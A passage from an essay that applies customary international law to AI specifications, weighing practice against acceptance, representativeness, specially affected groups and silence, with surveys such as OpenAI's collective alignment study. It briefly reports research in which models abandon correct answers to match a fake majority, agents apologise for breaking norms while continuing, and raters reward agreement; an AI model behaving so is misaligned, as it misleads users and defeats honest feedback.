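Lepard goes further and calls acceptance the essence of custom. In his theory, practice is one kind of evidence of what states want, and a rule can arise without practice. He argues that this describes the Court's decisions, especially on human rights, better than the two-element formula the Court recites. To keep out judges' own preferences, he ties the inquiry to ethical principles that states have endorsed, for instance in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He would consider the views of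 all states, rich and poor, but give more weight to governments that take account of their people's views. The aim is attractive, but somebody would have to grade the governments, and past attempts to do that have gone badly.

Chimni criticises custom whether it is derived mainly from what states do or from what they accept as binding, and wants lawyers to consult the "juridical conscience of humankind" as well. Lepard welcomes the intention but finds the phrase too vague to settle a real conflict, such as one between a country's right to exploit its forests and everyone else's interest in the climate. The American law professor J. Patrick Kelly had gone further in 2000, arguing that nobody really establishes what most states accept, so custom lets judges and scholars present their own preferences as law. Kelly argued that states should make general rules by treaty instead.

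Both approaches have favoured some states. Putting practice first helps those with navies, large foreign ministries and published archives. Putting acceptance first seems fairer, because small states can speak at the UN as easily as large ones, and former colonies have had a majority in the General Assembly since the 1960s. But judges and scholars still have to decide which speeches express a legal view, and they have often relied on sources from a few countries. Some jurists have also counted only certain states' acceptance. In the *Lotus* case, the Dutch judge Bernard Loder dissented partly because he thought international law rested on a general consensus of opinion among "civilized States".

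Appeals to usage in AI specifications carry the same two risks. A clause about what people do favours those who left the most records, and a clause about what they accept as binding favours those the developer asked. Requiring both elements, as the Commission does, is therefore the better model for drafters, because evidence of one can expose mistakes about the other.

### Four ways to map the elements onto training

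Some parts of model training look as though they could supply practice or *opinio juris*. Treating all the pretraining text as practice is the simplest idea, but it would misrepresent what people do. Although the text describes more conduct than any survey could, and international law counts some words as practice, most text is talk about conduct, and people tend to write about what is unusual. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme reported in 2013 that a very large collection of text mentioned murdering more often than breathing. Hardly anyone posts a message to say that they paid their bus fare, so a developer who counted mentions would overestimate how many people dodge fares, even if the text covered every country.

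The quantity of text also misleads because a person who posts ten thousand comments has far more influence in training text than one who posts a single comment. A lawyer, by contrast, assesses each state's practice as a whole, however many documents the state has published.

The text also contains many reactions to conduct, such as remarks that a guest was rude or that a landlord had no right to keep the deposit. Treating this approval and blame as *opinio juris* is the best of the four mappings, because such remarks resemble diplomatic protests and show what people hold against one another. Excuses in the text are useful for the same reason.

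Disapproval is hard to interpret because it has many sources. "You should floss", "you should return what you borrow" and "you shouldn't wear brown shoes with a black suit" have similar grammar, but only returning what you borrow is clearly something you owe to another person. Some sentences, such as "You always tip twenty percent here", both report a practice and recommend it. People with a grievance probably write more than people without one, so a quarrel among a few may look like a general view.

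In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, whether the sentence says that a father hit his son or that a neighbour thought it was wrong. Nothing labels the first as conduct and the second as a judgment about it. A large model still learns a lot about the difference from context and can explain it when asked, but it may not apply the difference when a clause requires it to follow norms.

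Raters' judgments in post-training look more like *opinio juris*, the acceptance of a practice as binding, because a rater's job is to judge. But a rater usually compares two answers and may prefer one for reasons unrelated to any norm. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a paper against training AI on aggregated preferences, points out that people without expertise treat length, fluency and confidence as signs of quality.

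Raters also work for pay and follow instructions. Under the Commission's conclusions, a state provides no evidence of custom when it follows a rule only because a treaty or domestic law requires it to. A rater who marks an answer down because the guidelines require it is in much the same position. And while a government limits what it can do by accepting a rule, a rater in Manila who approves an answer about landlords' duties takes on no duty to any tenant.

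Communities sustain norms partly by rewarding and punishing, so training a model on ratings could also help sustain a norm. Anagnou and Salge (2026) consider this objection in *In Search of Machine Normativity* and partly agree. They describe such training as an unusual kind of social maintenance, because the developer supplies both the reward and the model's only reason to care about it. The reward stops when the model is released, but the model keeps acting as though people's approval mattered to it. Its behaviour then shows what the developer once rewarded, but doesn't show that any community now expects the same.

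The remaining idea is to treat the specification as a treaty that codifies custom. The Commission distinguishes three ways a treaty rule can correspond to custom. The treaty may have recorded an existing rule, consolidated an emerging one, or led states into a practice that later became law. A reviewer can ask which of these the drafter is claiming for a clause. A clause against helping slave traders records an old rule. A clause requiring an AI agent to ask before spending a user's money may be starting a new practice, and its drafter shouldn't describe it as what people already expect.

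The analogy between treaties and specifications fails because the people whose norms a specification invokes, unlike the parties to a treaty, have not agreed to be bound. Under the North Sea judgment, the conduct of states that were applying the convention was not evidence of custom. Similarly, a model's compliance with its specification is not evidence that people accept the specification.

The Court doubted that equidistance was a general rule partly because the convention let states opt out of the article by entering a reservation. Similarly, if users can switch a behaviour off, the developer probably doesn't regard it as something that everyone owes to everyone else, so the clause shouldn't describe it as an obligation.

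Training therefore leaves a drafter with some evidence of what people do and somewhat better evidence of what they accept as binding, mixed in the same text. To separate the two, the drafter needs evidence from outside that text, such as a survey. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who studies social norms, asks people what they do, what they think others do, and what they think others expect of them. Someone may floss every night without criticizing people who don't or expecting anyone to comment, and these questions would show that flossing is only a habit for that person.

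### Whether models keep the two apart

Evidence suggests that models blend what is common with what is good. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Sivaprasad and colleagues told models how much time people spent on an invented activity and how good or bad each amount was. When they asked a model to pick an amount, its choice tended to shift from the average towards the amounts rated as good. They found the same shift with real quantities in areas such as public health.

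Americans did something similar in earlier experiments by the psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe, placing the "normal" amount of television between the average amount and the ideal one. A model instructed to do what is normal may therefore produce a compromise that matches neither what people do nor what they approve of. That might be harmless in a question about etiquette, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know how long patients usually take to recover.

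A different problem is whether a model can watch a group and work out which of its habits the group enforces. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) tested this with small communities of AI agents answering difficult exam questions. Two established agents shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response." The researchers made all 48 rules arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't know them from training.

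A newcomer with only a record of earlier debates largely failed to learn the rules, even with a frontier model. The researchers then added a component that inferred the rule and edited the newcomer's answers to fit it. They tried four designs, including one that compared answers that had earned a reply with those that had not. The component helped, but results varied a lot with the model and the type of rule.

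Then they gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also tended to copy the most quirks. In one case, the only enforced rule was to include a certain symbol, but the component's written summary of the rule also listed a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. Designs that took refusals into account reduced the copying somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

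Putting the AI systems at a disadvantage for copying didn't help either. The researchers limited answers to 200 words and introduced quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Nearly all the systems got worse at both answering the exam questions and following the rule, and both scores fell by more than half for the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B. By contrast, preschool children in comparable experiments copy pointless actions less often when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

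The newcomer was a small model, although larger ones helped it infer the rules, and stronger newcomers might do better. Real customs are also less arbitrary than the experiment's rules, so a model can draw on what it already knows about them. Enforcement is also not quite the same as acceptance, because a group can punish people for breaking a rule that most members privately think is silly. But the experiment isolates a version of the mistake France made in the *Lotus* case, which was to treat a regularity as a rule.

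Anagnou and Salge propose a way to test for that mistake in groups of agents. The tester removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other and checks whether the behaviour continues. If it does, and no such pressure sustained it earlier, it isn't a norm of that group. For example, animals in a dry region may all drink at the same water hole only because there is no other.

Anagnou and Salge apply this distinction to a 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which models often gave up a correct answer after reading that everyone else had chosen the same wrong one. The other participants were only lines of text in the prompt and could do nothing to the model. Anagnou and Salge call the result an "emulated regularity", meaning the model reproduces a human habit of conforming without the social pressure that produced it. A model's agreement with a majority therefore can't show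 that anyone ought to agree. They also warn that an agent may apologise for breaking a norm and keep breaking it, so testers should record what it does as well as what it says.

### What one norm taxonomy leaves out

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the lawyer's distinction. It sorts norms along six dimensions, including who is interacting, whether the wording describes or prescribes, and the "basis of adherence", meaning the source of the pressure to comply. That pressure can be formal, such as a law, or informal, such as expectations people learn while growing up.

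But they leave the basis of adherence out of their evaluation, because judging it would require a legal assessment. They test Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on norms from an existing dataset and report how often each model violates them. When the prompt didn't name the country, the violation rate for norms between people was 22% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. Another AI model decided what counted as a violation, and people had not yet checked its decisions. The figures don't distinguish slightly awkward advice about punctuality in Sudan from encouragement to break the law.

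Restoring the missing dimension would only partly help, because "informal" covers both a habit that nobody minds and a duty that people would end a friendship over. The label for wording doesn't separate the two either. The taxonomy lists "One must always address the eldest in the household in a polite manner", a norm from Singapore, as descriptive, although "must" normally expresses a requirement. A more useful label would record how people react when someone breaks the norm, and whether that person makes excuses.

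### The example of physical punishment

Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that show how far what people do can diverge from what they accept as binding. In a given month, about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent "discipline", but only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

These figures measure slightly different things. UNICEF's "violent discipline" includes shouting and insults, and UNICEF estimates that about six children in ten are physically punished. One figure also counts children and the other counts adults, so a parent who hits three children adds three to the count of children but at most one to the count of adults. Still, physical punishment seems to be much more common than the belief that it is necessary.

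Suppose a father says his five-year-old keeps hitting her brother, and asks whether it would be normal to smack her. The answer depends on what the specification treats as a norm.

| What the clause appeals to | Evidence | What the model would tell him |
|---|---|---|
| What most families do | About six in ten children experience physical punishment | A smack is a normal response |
| What most adults worldwide think necessary | About 30% think physical punishment necessary | Most adults don't think he needs to smack her |
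| What most adults in his country think necessary | Varies, with a majority in some countries | In those countries, that he should |

The practice-based clause repeats France's mistake in the opposite direction by treating how often parents hit children as evidence that they are entitled to. The acceptance-based clause rests on better evidence, but that evidence is easy to overstate. The 70% who didn't call smacking necessary may include many who think it is permissible. International law distinguishes between what states regard as required, permitted and prohibited. The UNICEF question covers only whether smacking is required, so it gives no basis for telling the father that most people think smacking is wrong.

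The reasoning in *Nicaragua* suggests that the next survey would do better to ask what parents say after smacking a child. A mother who says she lost her temper and regrets it has broken a norm she accepts, while one who says the smack taught her son respect is claiming a right. The gap between the two estimates suggests that regret is common, but the percentages don't measure it.

Both clauses also leave out the children, whose reaction would count if they were states. The UNICEF estimate of acceptance covers only adults, and a five-year-old can't easily object.

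### Whose aspirations

Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers should train AI on people's aspirations. They argue that conduct and momentary reactions are poor guides to what people want when they think about it. For example, people say they want an honest assistant but reward one that agrees with them.

They illustrate this with *wasta*, the use of personal connections. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job this way was common. Kazeev and Phan see the habit as a reasonable response to corrupt institutions, but fear that a model that helped users fit in with local hiring would keep those institutions going. They find similar habits in richer countries. In the European Union, 68% of people agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

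They therefore propose a fixed minimum. The model should aim at competence, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and respect local differences once that minimum is met. Date formats can follow local usage, and so can advice that weighs duty to parents against independence. In the terms of customary law, this position is acceptance-led and somewhat resembles Lepard's, since it ranks what people would like the rule to be above what they do.

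An obvious objection is that someone must choose whose aspirations count. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that training on ratings isn't democratic anyway, because it reflects whichever people the developer's budget covered. To the charge that their floor is Western, they reply that its parts are judged by something other than opinion. For example, a statement is accurate if it matches the facts, no matter which culture valued accuracy first.

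This works well for accuracy, but the floor doesn't clearly settle their example of punishment. They report that physical punishment in the home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model can discuss it accurately and honestly, which leaves competence. They judge competence by the user's goal, and they treat a disputed goal as a legitimate difference of values. If the father wants quiet by bedtime, evidence about his daughter's mental health years later matters to that goal only if someone decides that it should. That decision requires a judgment about what adults owe to children, which the floor doesn't include.

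Aspirations can also be harsher than practice. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. Many respondents were presumably saying how they think people ought to live. In those countries, an acceptance-based clause that protected children from a common practice would also turn the model against gay users. A drafter who switches between practice and acceptance to get the preferred answer is no longer following usage.

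For punishment, the drafter could rely on Article 19 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires states to protect children from all forms of physical or mental violence. The committee that monitors the Convention reads this as requiring states to prohibit corporal punishment. Every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention, but many of those governments still allow parents to hit their children, so a lawyer would struggle to prove that custom forbids it. The Convention also binds states rather than parents.

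A workable clause would have the model tell the father what research has found about the effects of smacking, what the law is where he lives, and what else he could try. The model could say how common smacking is, without presenting that as a reason to do it. The drafter would have to record that the company chose to put the child's welfare first, because parents' usage doesn't establish that priority.

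## Choose what to count and test whether the usage is general

Evidence that people follow a practice and feel bound by it will come from some groups and not others, and those groups will rarely agree completely. International law also requires the practice to be general, meaning widespread, representative and consistent. To apply this test to an AI specification, a reviewer first has to decide whether to count people, pages of text or communities, because each can lead to a different verdict.

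### What makes a practice general

Whether a practice is widespread depends on how many states take part compared with how many had occasion to. Nearly every government exchanges ambassadors, so a lawyer who claims a rule about embassies has to show practice from most of the world. On other subjects few states ever have to act, so less practice may be enough. The International Law Commission (2018) therefore sets no fixed number. A fairly small group may be enough if the other states do not object to the practice and generally accept it as law. An Australian court considered the lower limit in a 2016 case about whether custom allowed private people to acquire land that belonged to no state. It was reluctant to rule out proving a custom from a small number of instances, but said that proof gets harder as the number falls.

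If the threshold were a fixed number, such as thirty states, thirty landlocked countries could meet it even for a rule about fishing. The practice therefore has to be representative too. For a rule on foreign investment, for example, a lawyer has to look at both the states that export capital and those that receive it.

Judges can still disagree about when a practice is representative. In the 1969 North Sea case, the Polish judge Manfred Lachs looked for support from states on every continent and with different political, economic and legal systems. He thought the equidistance method for drawing seabed boundaries had that support, but the majority disagreed.

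Consistency requires comparable cases, in surveys as well as in law. Most people in two countries might agree that a dinner guest should bring something, but mean a bottle of wine in one country and sweets for the children in the other. A drafter can count the two groups together only if the clause says no more than "bring something".

Courts don't always apply the test strictly. *A Melting Snowball*, an article on custom among limited groups of states, suggests that some norms the International Court of Justice has treated as general may not be general.

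### Specially affected states

A specially affected state is one whose practice gets extra weight because a rule concerns it more than other states. The idea comes from the North Sea judgment, which required extensive and virtually uniform practice, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected". For seabed boundaries, the specially affected states are those with a coast and a neighbour. Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, lists Switzerland and Uganda among the parties to the 1958 convention that contained the equidistance method. Neither has any seabed to divide, so their support is little evidence of how states divide it.

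The Court has never explained what makes a state specially affected, or what happens if such a state disagrees with the rest. Two of its judges gave conflicting answers in 1974, when Britain and West Germany challenged Iceland's decision to claim exclusive fishing rights within 50 miles of its coast. According to *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025), Federico de Castro considered Iceland specially affected because its economy depended almost entirely on fish. Sture Petrén looked instead at the countries whose boats would lose their fishing grounds, and thought their constant protests were enough to prevent a new rule. Both sides had a lot to lose, so calling a state specially affected couldn't settle which practice should prevail.

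### Nuclear weapons and the laws of war

In 1995 the United States used the idea to argue that custom did not prohibit nuclear weapons. It told the Court that no such rule could arise "over the objection of the nuclear weapon States", whose interests it considered the most specially affected. Britain also counted countries with such weapons on their territory, which enlarged the group of objectors.

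The Court neither accepted nor rejected this argument. It may have alluded to it when it said that the practice of deterrence stood in the way of a ban, but Heller finds the passage too unclear to be sure. Shi Jiuyong, a Chinese judge, objected to giving undue weight to the states that relied on deterrence, because the international community rests on sovereign equality. Judges Weeramantry and Shahabuddeen dissented, partly because they thought nuclear weapons specially affect every state. That seems right, since fallout crosses borders and a nuclear war can harm countries that have no nuclear weapons.

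The United States made a similar argument about conventional war. The Red Cross study of 2005 treated every state as having a legal interest in the laws of war and gave each state's practice equal weight. A post on Völkerrechtsblog describes this method as a "global headcount". American officials replied that states with more experience of armed conflict should count for more than those with little.

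An army that has fought often may know which rules soldiers can follow under fire, but a country can also gain experience by being bombed. Laos has seldom sent troops abroad, yet its people know more than most about unexploded bombs. The US Defense Department's 2015 manual on the law of war partly accepts this, since it recognizes that occupied states may be specially affected as well as occupying ones.

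### The debate in the Commission, and Chimni's charge

In 2014 Michael Wood, who was preparing the conclusions, proposed a provision on specially affected states. The South African member Dire Tladi had doubts about it, and Wood moved the idea from the text to the commentary. The US government asked the Commission to keep it in the final product.

According to the International Law Commission's records, members returned to the question in 2018. Pavel Šturma of the Czech Republic replied to Tladi that the concept of specially affected states did not favour great powers, since landlocked states could be specially affected by rules on access to the sea. Huang Huikang of China said the concept was objective and applied to any state with specific interests in a rule, whatever its size or wealth. He said such states would probably produce more practice, which would naturally receive more attention,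 but he warned against looking only at them. In its final commentary, the Commission called the participation of specially affected states an "indispensable factor" and said that the term does not refer to states' relative power.

Chimni also thinks that power decides whether a practice counts as general. He quotes the International Law Association's 2000 report, which says that a practice cannot become general custom if "important actors" do not accept it. The report adds that customary systems are rarely completely democratic and that the more important participants play a particularly significant role. Chimni believes this neutral language hides a definition of "representative" that depends on power. The American arguments about nuclear weapons and war are good evidence for that charge.

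The main reply is that poorer states can use the doctrine too. Heller concludes that a coherent version would give states in the Global South significant power over custom. Opinio Juris' *New Essay* (2017), a law blog's summary of the argument, calls the American version "fatally flawed". Sulaiman points out that the International Law Association also said that the states that are specially affected vary with the circumstances, and that it did not require major powers to take part in every rule.

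Governments have begun to argue this way. In the proceedings over the Chagos Islands, which Britain separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence, the African Union argued that former colonies were specially affected by rules on decolonisation. Pakistan cited that argument when the Court considered states' duties on climate change, and said the doctrine was not reserved for the powerful.

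So far they have had little success. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court did distinguish specially affected states from others, but it was discussing what remedies they could seek, which is a different question from whose practice makes custom. Sulaiman acknowledges that the new reading has not yet produced definite results. The reply shows that the doctrine can serve poorer states, but Chimni's charge describes fairly well how powerful states have used it.

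### Who is specially affected by an AI norm

Developers have an obvious claim to be specially affected, since they carry out a specification and pay for it. Like the nuclear powers, they can say that nobody else has comparable experience. That experience is useful evidence of what a model can do and what a safeguard would cost, but counting a developer's own practice as evidence of accepted norms would be circular.

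Heavy users have a better claim on some subjects. A programmer who works with a model all day has more at stake in how it reports a failed test than someone who asks it for recipes. But a norm about describing religious customs may hardly affect the programmer, however many messages she sends. Heavy users can also change many default behaviours for themselves, and companies have commercial reasons to listen to them.

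Some people will never use the model that describes their languages and customs. They can't change the settings in other people's conversations, and they may not find out how the model describes them. If an employer reads in a model's output that people from some region usually avoid eye contact because they are dishonest, an applicant from there could lose a job without knowing why. These people have the strongest claim to have their usage counted in clauses about culture and religion, though not in clauses about how the model formats code.

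OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows how a general sample can miss them. About 1,000 people in 19 countries said what a good answer to various questions should do or avoid. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage to several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, some wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted a discussion of gender equality.

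The researchers then reduced each list to a few highly rated criteria that did not conflict. For the Senegal question, they kept the criteria for a neutral tone, cited economic facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, and dropped those for Islamic context and limited moral commentary. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among their participants.

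Perhaps a good answer should mention gender equality anyway. Many women in polygynous marriages might insist on it, and their husbands might disagree. But a drafter can't learn what either group wants from the short list. OpenAI doesn't name Senegal among the countries where participants lived, and even a Senegalese participant might have been a student in Dakar.

The Commission's commentary requires a lawyer to consider how far specially affected states took part in a practice, but it gives no formula for weighting them. An AI developer doesn't need a formula for specially affected groups either. It can recruit enough people from the group a clause affects, report their answers separately, and explain any decision to override them.

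### An invented example with five communities

Suppose a drafter wants to write that it is generally accepted for adults to choose a career against their parents' wishes. The relevant population consists of five communities, which differ in size, how much text they have published, and how many of their members endorse the norm. All the figures below are invented.

| Community | Share of population | Share of text | Members who endorse the norm |
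|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 3% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 7% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| D | 12% | 25% | 80% |
| E | 8% | 55% | 90% |

To find overall support, the drafter multiplies each community's endorsement by its weight and adds the results. Weighting by population gives 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.12 × 80 + 0.08 × 90, or about 39%. If the drafter requires more than half for acceptance, the usage fails with these weights but can pass with others.

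| What counts | Support | Verdict by simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each person equally | 39% | Not accepted |
| Each piece of text equally | 76% | Accepted |
| Each community equally | 52% | Accepted |
| Each community equally, with D and E doubled | 61% | Accepted |
| Each community equally, with A and B doubled | 44% | Not accepted |

Weighting by population counts everyone equally, so it is the natural choice for a claim about what most people accept. But it lets large communities settle questions that mostly concern small ones. A and B together have 60% of the population, so if all their members agreed, they could decide what is normal at an E wedding.

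The case for weighting by text is mainly practical, because the text already exists and the weights roughly match what a model would learn from it if every page had the same influence. The imbalance can be large in real training corpora, as the language shares given earlier show. Heller quotes the British lawyer Michael Akehurst, who wrote in 1976 that some states have more influence on custom because their practice is more frequent or better publicised, not because it is intrinsically more important. Community E's text is better publicised in the same sense. Weighting by text therefore helps to predict what an untreated model might say, but it doesn't justify letting E's members decide what counts as accepted.

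Giving each community equal weight resembles the equality of states and keeps small communities from disappearing, but it also gives each member of E more than four times the influence of a member of A. The result also depends on how the drafter divides people into communities. If D and E were treated as a single community, 84% of its members would endorse the norm, but the average across the four communities would be only 43.5%, which would change the verdict even though nobody had changed their mind.

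Giving D and E extra weight might be reasonable if their members used the model far more than others did and the clause concerned its everyday behaviour. For this clause, a drafter could make at least as good a case for giving A and B extra weight, because a model that calls disobedience normal could cause a serious family quarrel there. Doubling the weight of D and E raises support to 61%, and doubling the weight of A and B lowers it to 44%, so a drafter who chooses the specially affected communities after seeing the survey can get either verdict.

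An international lawyer would probably reject the claim without choosing among these weights. The Court looks for virtually uniform practice, and here endorsement ranges from 20% to 90%. In three of the five communities, which together have 80% of the population, most members do not endorse the norm. Even the 76% figure would not change that conclusion, because it comes almost entirely from D and E.

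The drafter could still write that most people in D and E accept such a choice and most people in A, B and C do not. The model could then give an accurate answer to a daughter in A who is about to turn down the family business. A reviewer should ask for the figures by community before looking at any average, and ask the drafter to set the weights before collecting the data. If different reasonable weights lead to opposite conclusions, the drafter shouldn't call the norm generally accepted.

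### OpenAI's public survey

OpenAI has tried to find out whether the public agrees with its specification. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company's pilot studies, with around 1,000 people, did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The company reported a larger effort in *Collective alignment* on 27 August 2025. This was the first survey of the people who supplied the criteria about Senegal.

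The participants lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, so US residents had roughly eight times their proportional share. Others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

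Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's rules on those subjects need more defence than an appeal to common opinion.

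But the 80% measures how well people's rankings matched one AI model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not the share of people who accept the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec. OpenAI also chose the requests to match parts of the document, so participants had little chance to raise subjects it left out.

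According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the survey led to changes, including OpenAI's clarification that its models may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that participants supported. It kept its restrictions on political content tailored to particular people or groups because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

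The decision on political content shows how a survey can leave out the people affected. A participant ranking answers to one request sees a user who wants a persuasive leaflet, but not the voters who would receive thousands of tailored leaflets. OpenAI had good reason to consider those voters, but its survey gave participants little reason to do so. Still, the company decided on the voters' behalf and did not ask participants about its final proposals. In effect, OpenAI had the veto that the United States claimed for the nuclear powers. That may be the right arrangement for a safety rule, but then the specification should justify the rule by the harm it prevents, not by public acceptance.

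### What people ask for in their own words

A different method makes people look much less united. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 written answers from an existing survey. Participants had described in two to five sentences how an AI model should always behave, rather than ranking answers. A researcher then sorted their requests into categories, such as politeness or creativity.

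Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% of participants mentioned it. The next most common category, helpfulness and friendliness, reached 23%. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted all sides of a question, some wanted sources experts trust, and a few wanted unpopular facts they thought others were suppressing. A model that cites the expert consensus on vaccines would satisfy the second group and might annoy the third. In the Commission's terms, this support is fairly widespread but not consistent, and a clause saying "people want truthful answers" would hide that.

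Participants disagreed about some other behaviours. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say or do), 65% asked for them and 23% rejected them. Some participants wanted a behaviour only when the user asked for it, which a choice between two answers can't record.

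These results do not contradict OpenAI's 80%. Someone who forgets to write "be honest" may still rank an honest answer first, so open questions exaggerate disagreement. Rankings can understate it, because two people may choose the same answer for incompatible reasons. The studies mostly agree where they overlap. Both found broad support for honest answers and for models that don't push their own opinions, and more conflict over limits on content.

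People's choices may also differ from their stated wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the survey participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, and in two cases the user preferred the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how ratings could reward inaccuracy even among people who say they want the truth.

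Their study also has weaknesses. Two people who independently sorted a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately. The sample covers 75 countries, presumably counted by birth, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that it includes people from only one African country and two South American ones. All the participants spoke English and did online tasks for pay.

### What such samples can support

With a random sample of a thousand people, a result of 50% would usually be accurate to within about three percentage points, which is enough for some purposes. But neither survey drew a random sample of the world, and adding more people of the same kind would not correct that. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* has a much larger dataset of 233,319 comparisons, but it covers people in only five countries.

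Dividing the sample by country or by request also leaves few people in each group. If OpenAI's participants outside the United States were spread evenly over the other 18 countries, there would be about 37 in each. Even with random sampling, a result of 50% from 37 people could be off by 16 points. Hitzig and colleagues report an even smaller average for each request, about 17 participants, which is fewer than the number of countries.

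Individual preferences can also vary a good deal even when the average is stable. To test their criteria, Hitzig and colleagues used them to score new answers, then asked both earlier participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank the same answers. Given two answers, the scores predicted which one placed higher in the combined ranking about 75% of the time. They predicted which one a single person preferred only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could therefore predict the group's preferences fairly well and still choose answers that disappoint many of its members.

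Surveys like these are better at disproving general acceptance than at proving it. The open answers refute any clause that says nobody reasonable wants a model to seem human, or that everybody does, since a few hundred people are enough to reveal dissent. Even if they all agreed, dissenters might live in a country that the survey left out or speak a language it did not accept. The surveys also asked mostly what people wanted from an AI model, so they show preferences more clearly than any sense of what people owe one another.

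A drafter who relies on such a survey should therefore name the people it covered, for example "most of about 1,000 English-reading adults in 19 countries preferred this answer". This claim is weaker than "generally accepted", but it can support a default that users are free to change. A claim about particular people needs evidence from them. For the question about polygyny, a few dozen interviews in Wolof and Pulaar with husbands and their wives would help a drafter more than survey answers from another thousand English readers.

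## Decide how to treat silence, objection and local usage

Only about a thousand people took part in OpenAI's survey, and almost no one else who uses its models has commented on the models' norms. Their silence may not mean that they agree, though a developer could read it that way. International lawyers face the same problem, because most governments never comment on most of what other governments do.

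### When silence counts as acceptance

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided that the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. According to the United Nations commentaries, a state was in a position to react only if it knew of the practice, or must have known because the practice was so public, and had the time and ability to respond. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when a practice harms the state's own rights or interests.

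Britain met both conditions in the Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries case of 1951. Norway had drawn straight lines between the outermost islands and rocks of its northern coast and kept foreign trawlers out of the water behind them. Britain argued that the lines enclosed too much sea. But Norway had used the method since a decree of 1869, and Britain did not formally protest until 1933. The British government said it had not known about the decree, but the International Court of Justice did not accept that a naval power with large fishing interests in the North Sea could have missed it. The court held that Britain's long silence was one of the reasons Norway could enforce its lines against British boats.

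The silence of weaker states is harder to interpret. *Revolution by Customary International Law?*, Kelly's 2018 reply to Chimni, describes the supposed rule that a country's territorial sea extended three miles from its coast. Powerful maritime states benefited from this supposed rule and could impose it by boarding ships. They also had more influence over the legal literature and the choice of judges. When governments tried to write the limit into a treaty, they discovered that they disagreed about it.

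Most users of an AI model are more like the weaker states than like Britain. They see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether an odd answer reflects a general norm or a single mistake. Suppose a man in Lagos asks how much to spend on a wedding present, and the answer assumes that the couple has a gift registry. He will probably add "in Nigeria" and ask again. He hasn't accepted the assumption but doesn't think it's worth a complaint.

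Users who dislike a model's norms may also leave. The developer then hears from the users who stayed, who are more likely to agree with the norms. It doesn't hear from people who never see how the model describes them, either.

Governments can at least read a published specification, but they have little reason to comment on a private company's views about etiquette, and few have staff to do it. Chimni quotes the American lawyer Anthony D'Amato, who observed in 1971 that most states don't protest even most acts they consider illegal, because protesting them all would leave their foreign offices time for little else. Silence might mean more on subjects governments do complain about, such as how a company's maps show a disputed border. Even there, a government's silence wouldn't show what its citizens accept.

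A developer can consult groups in a way that makes their silence some evidence that they don't object. For example, it could send a draft clause on end-of-life care to medical associations and patients' groups, in their own languages, with three months to reply and a named person to reply to. If a group that had answered earlier drafts didn't answer this one, the developer could reasonably infer that the group had no serious objection, but not that it thought the clause expressed a duty.

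### States that keep objecting

A persistent objector is a state that is exempt from a customary rule because it objected while the rule was forming. The International Law Commission requires the state to express the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. A state that first objects after the rule has formed is not exempt. The exemption covers only the objector, so the rule still applies among all other states.

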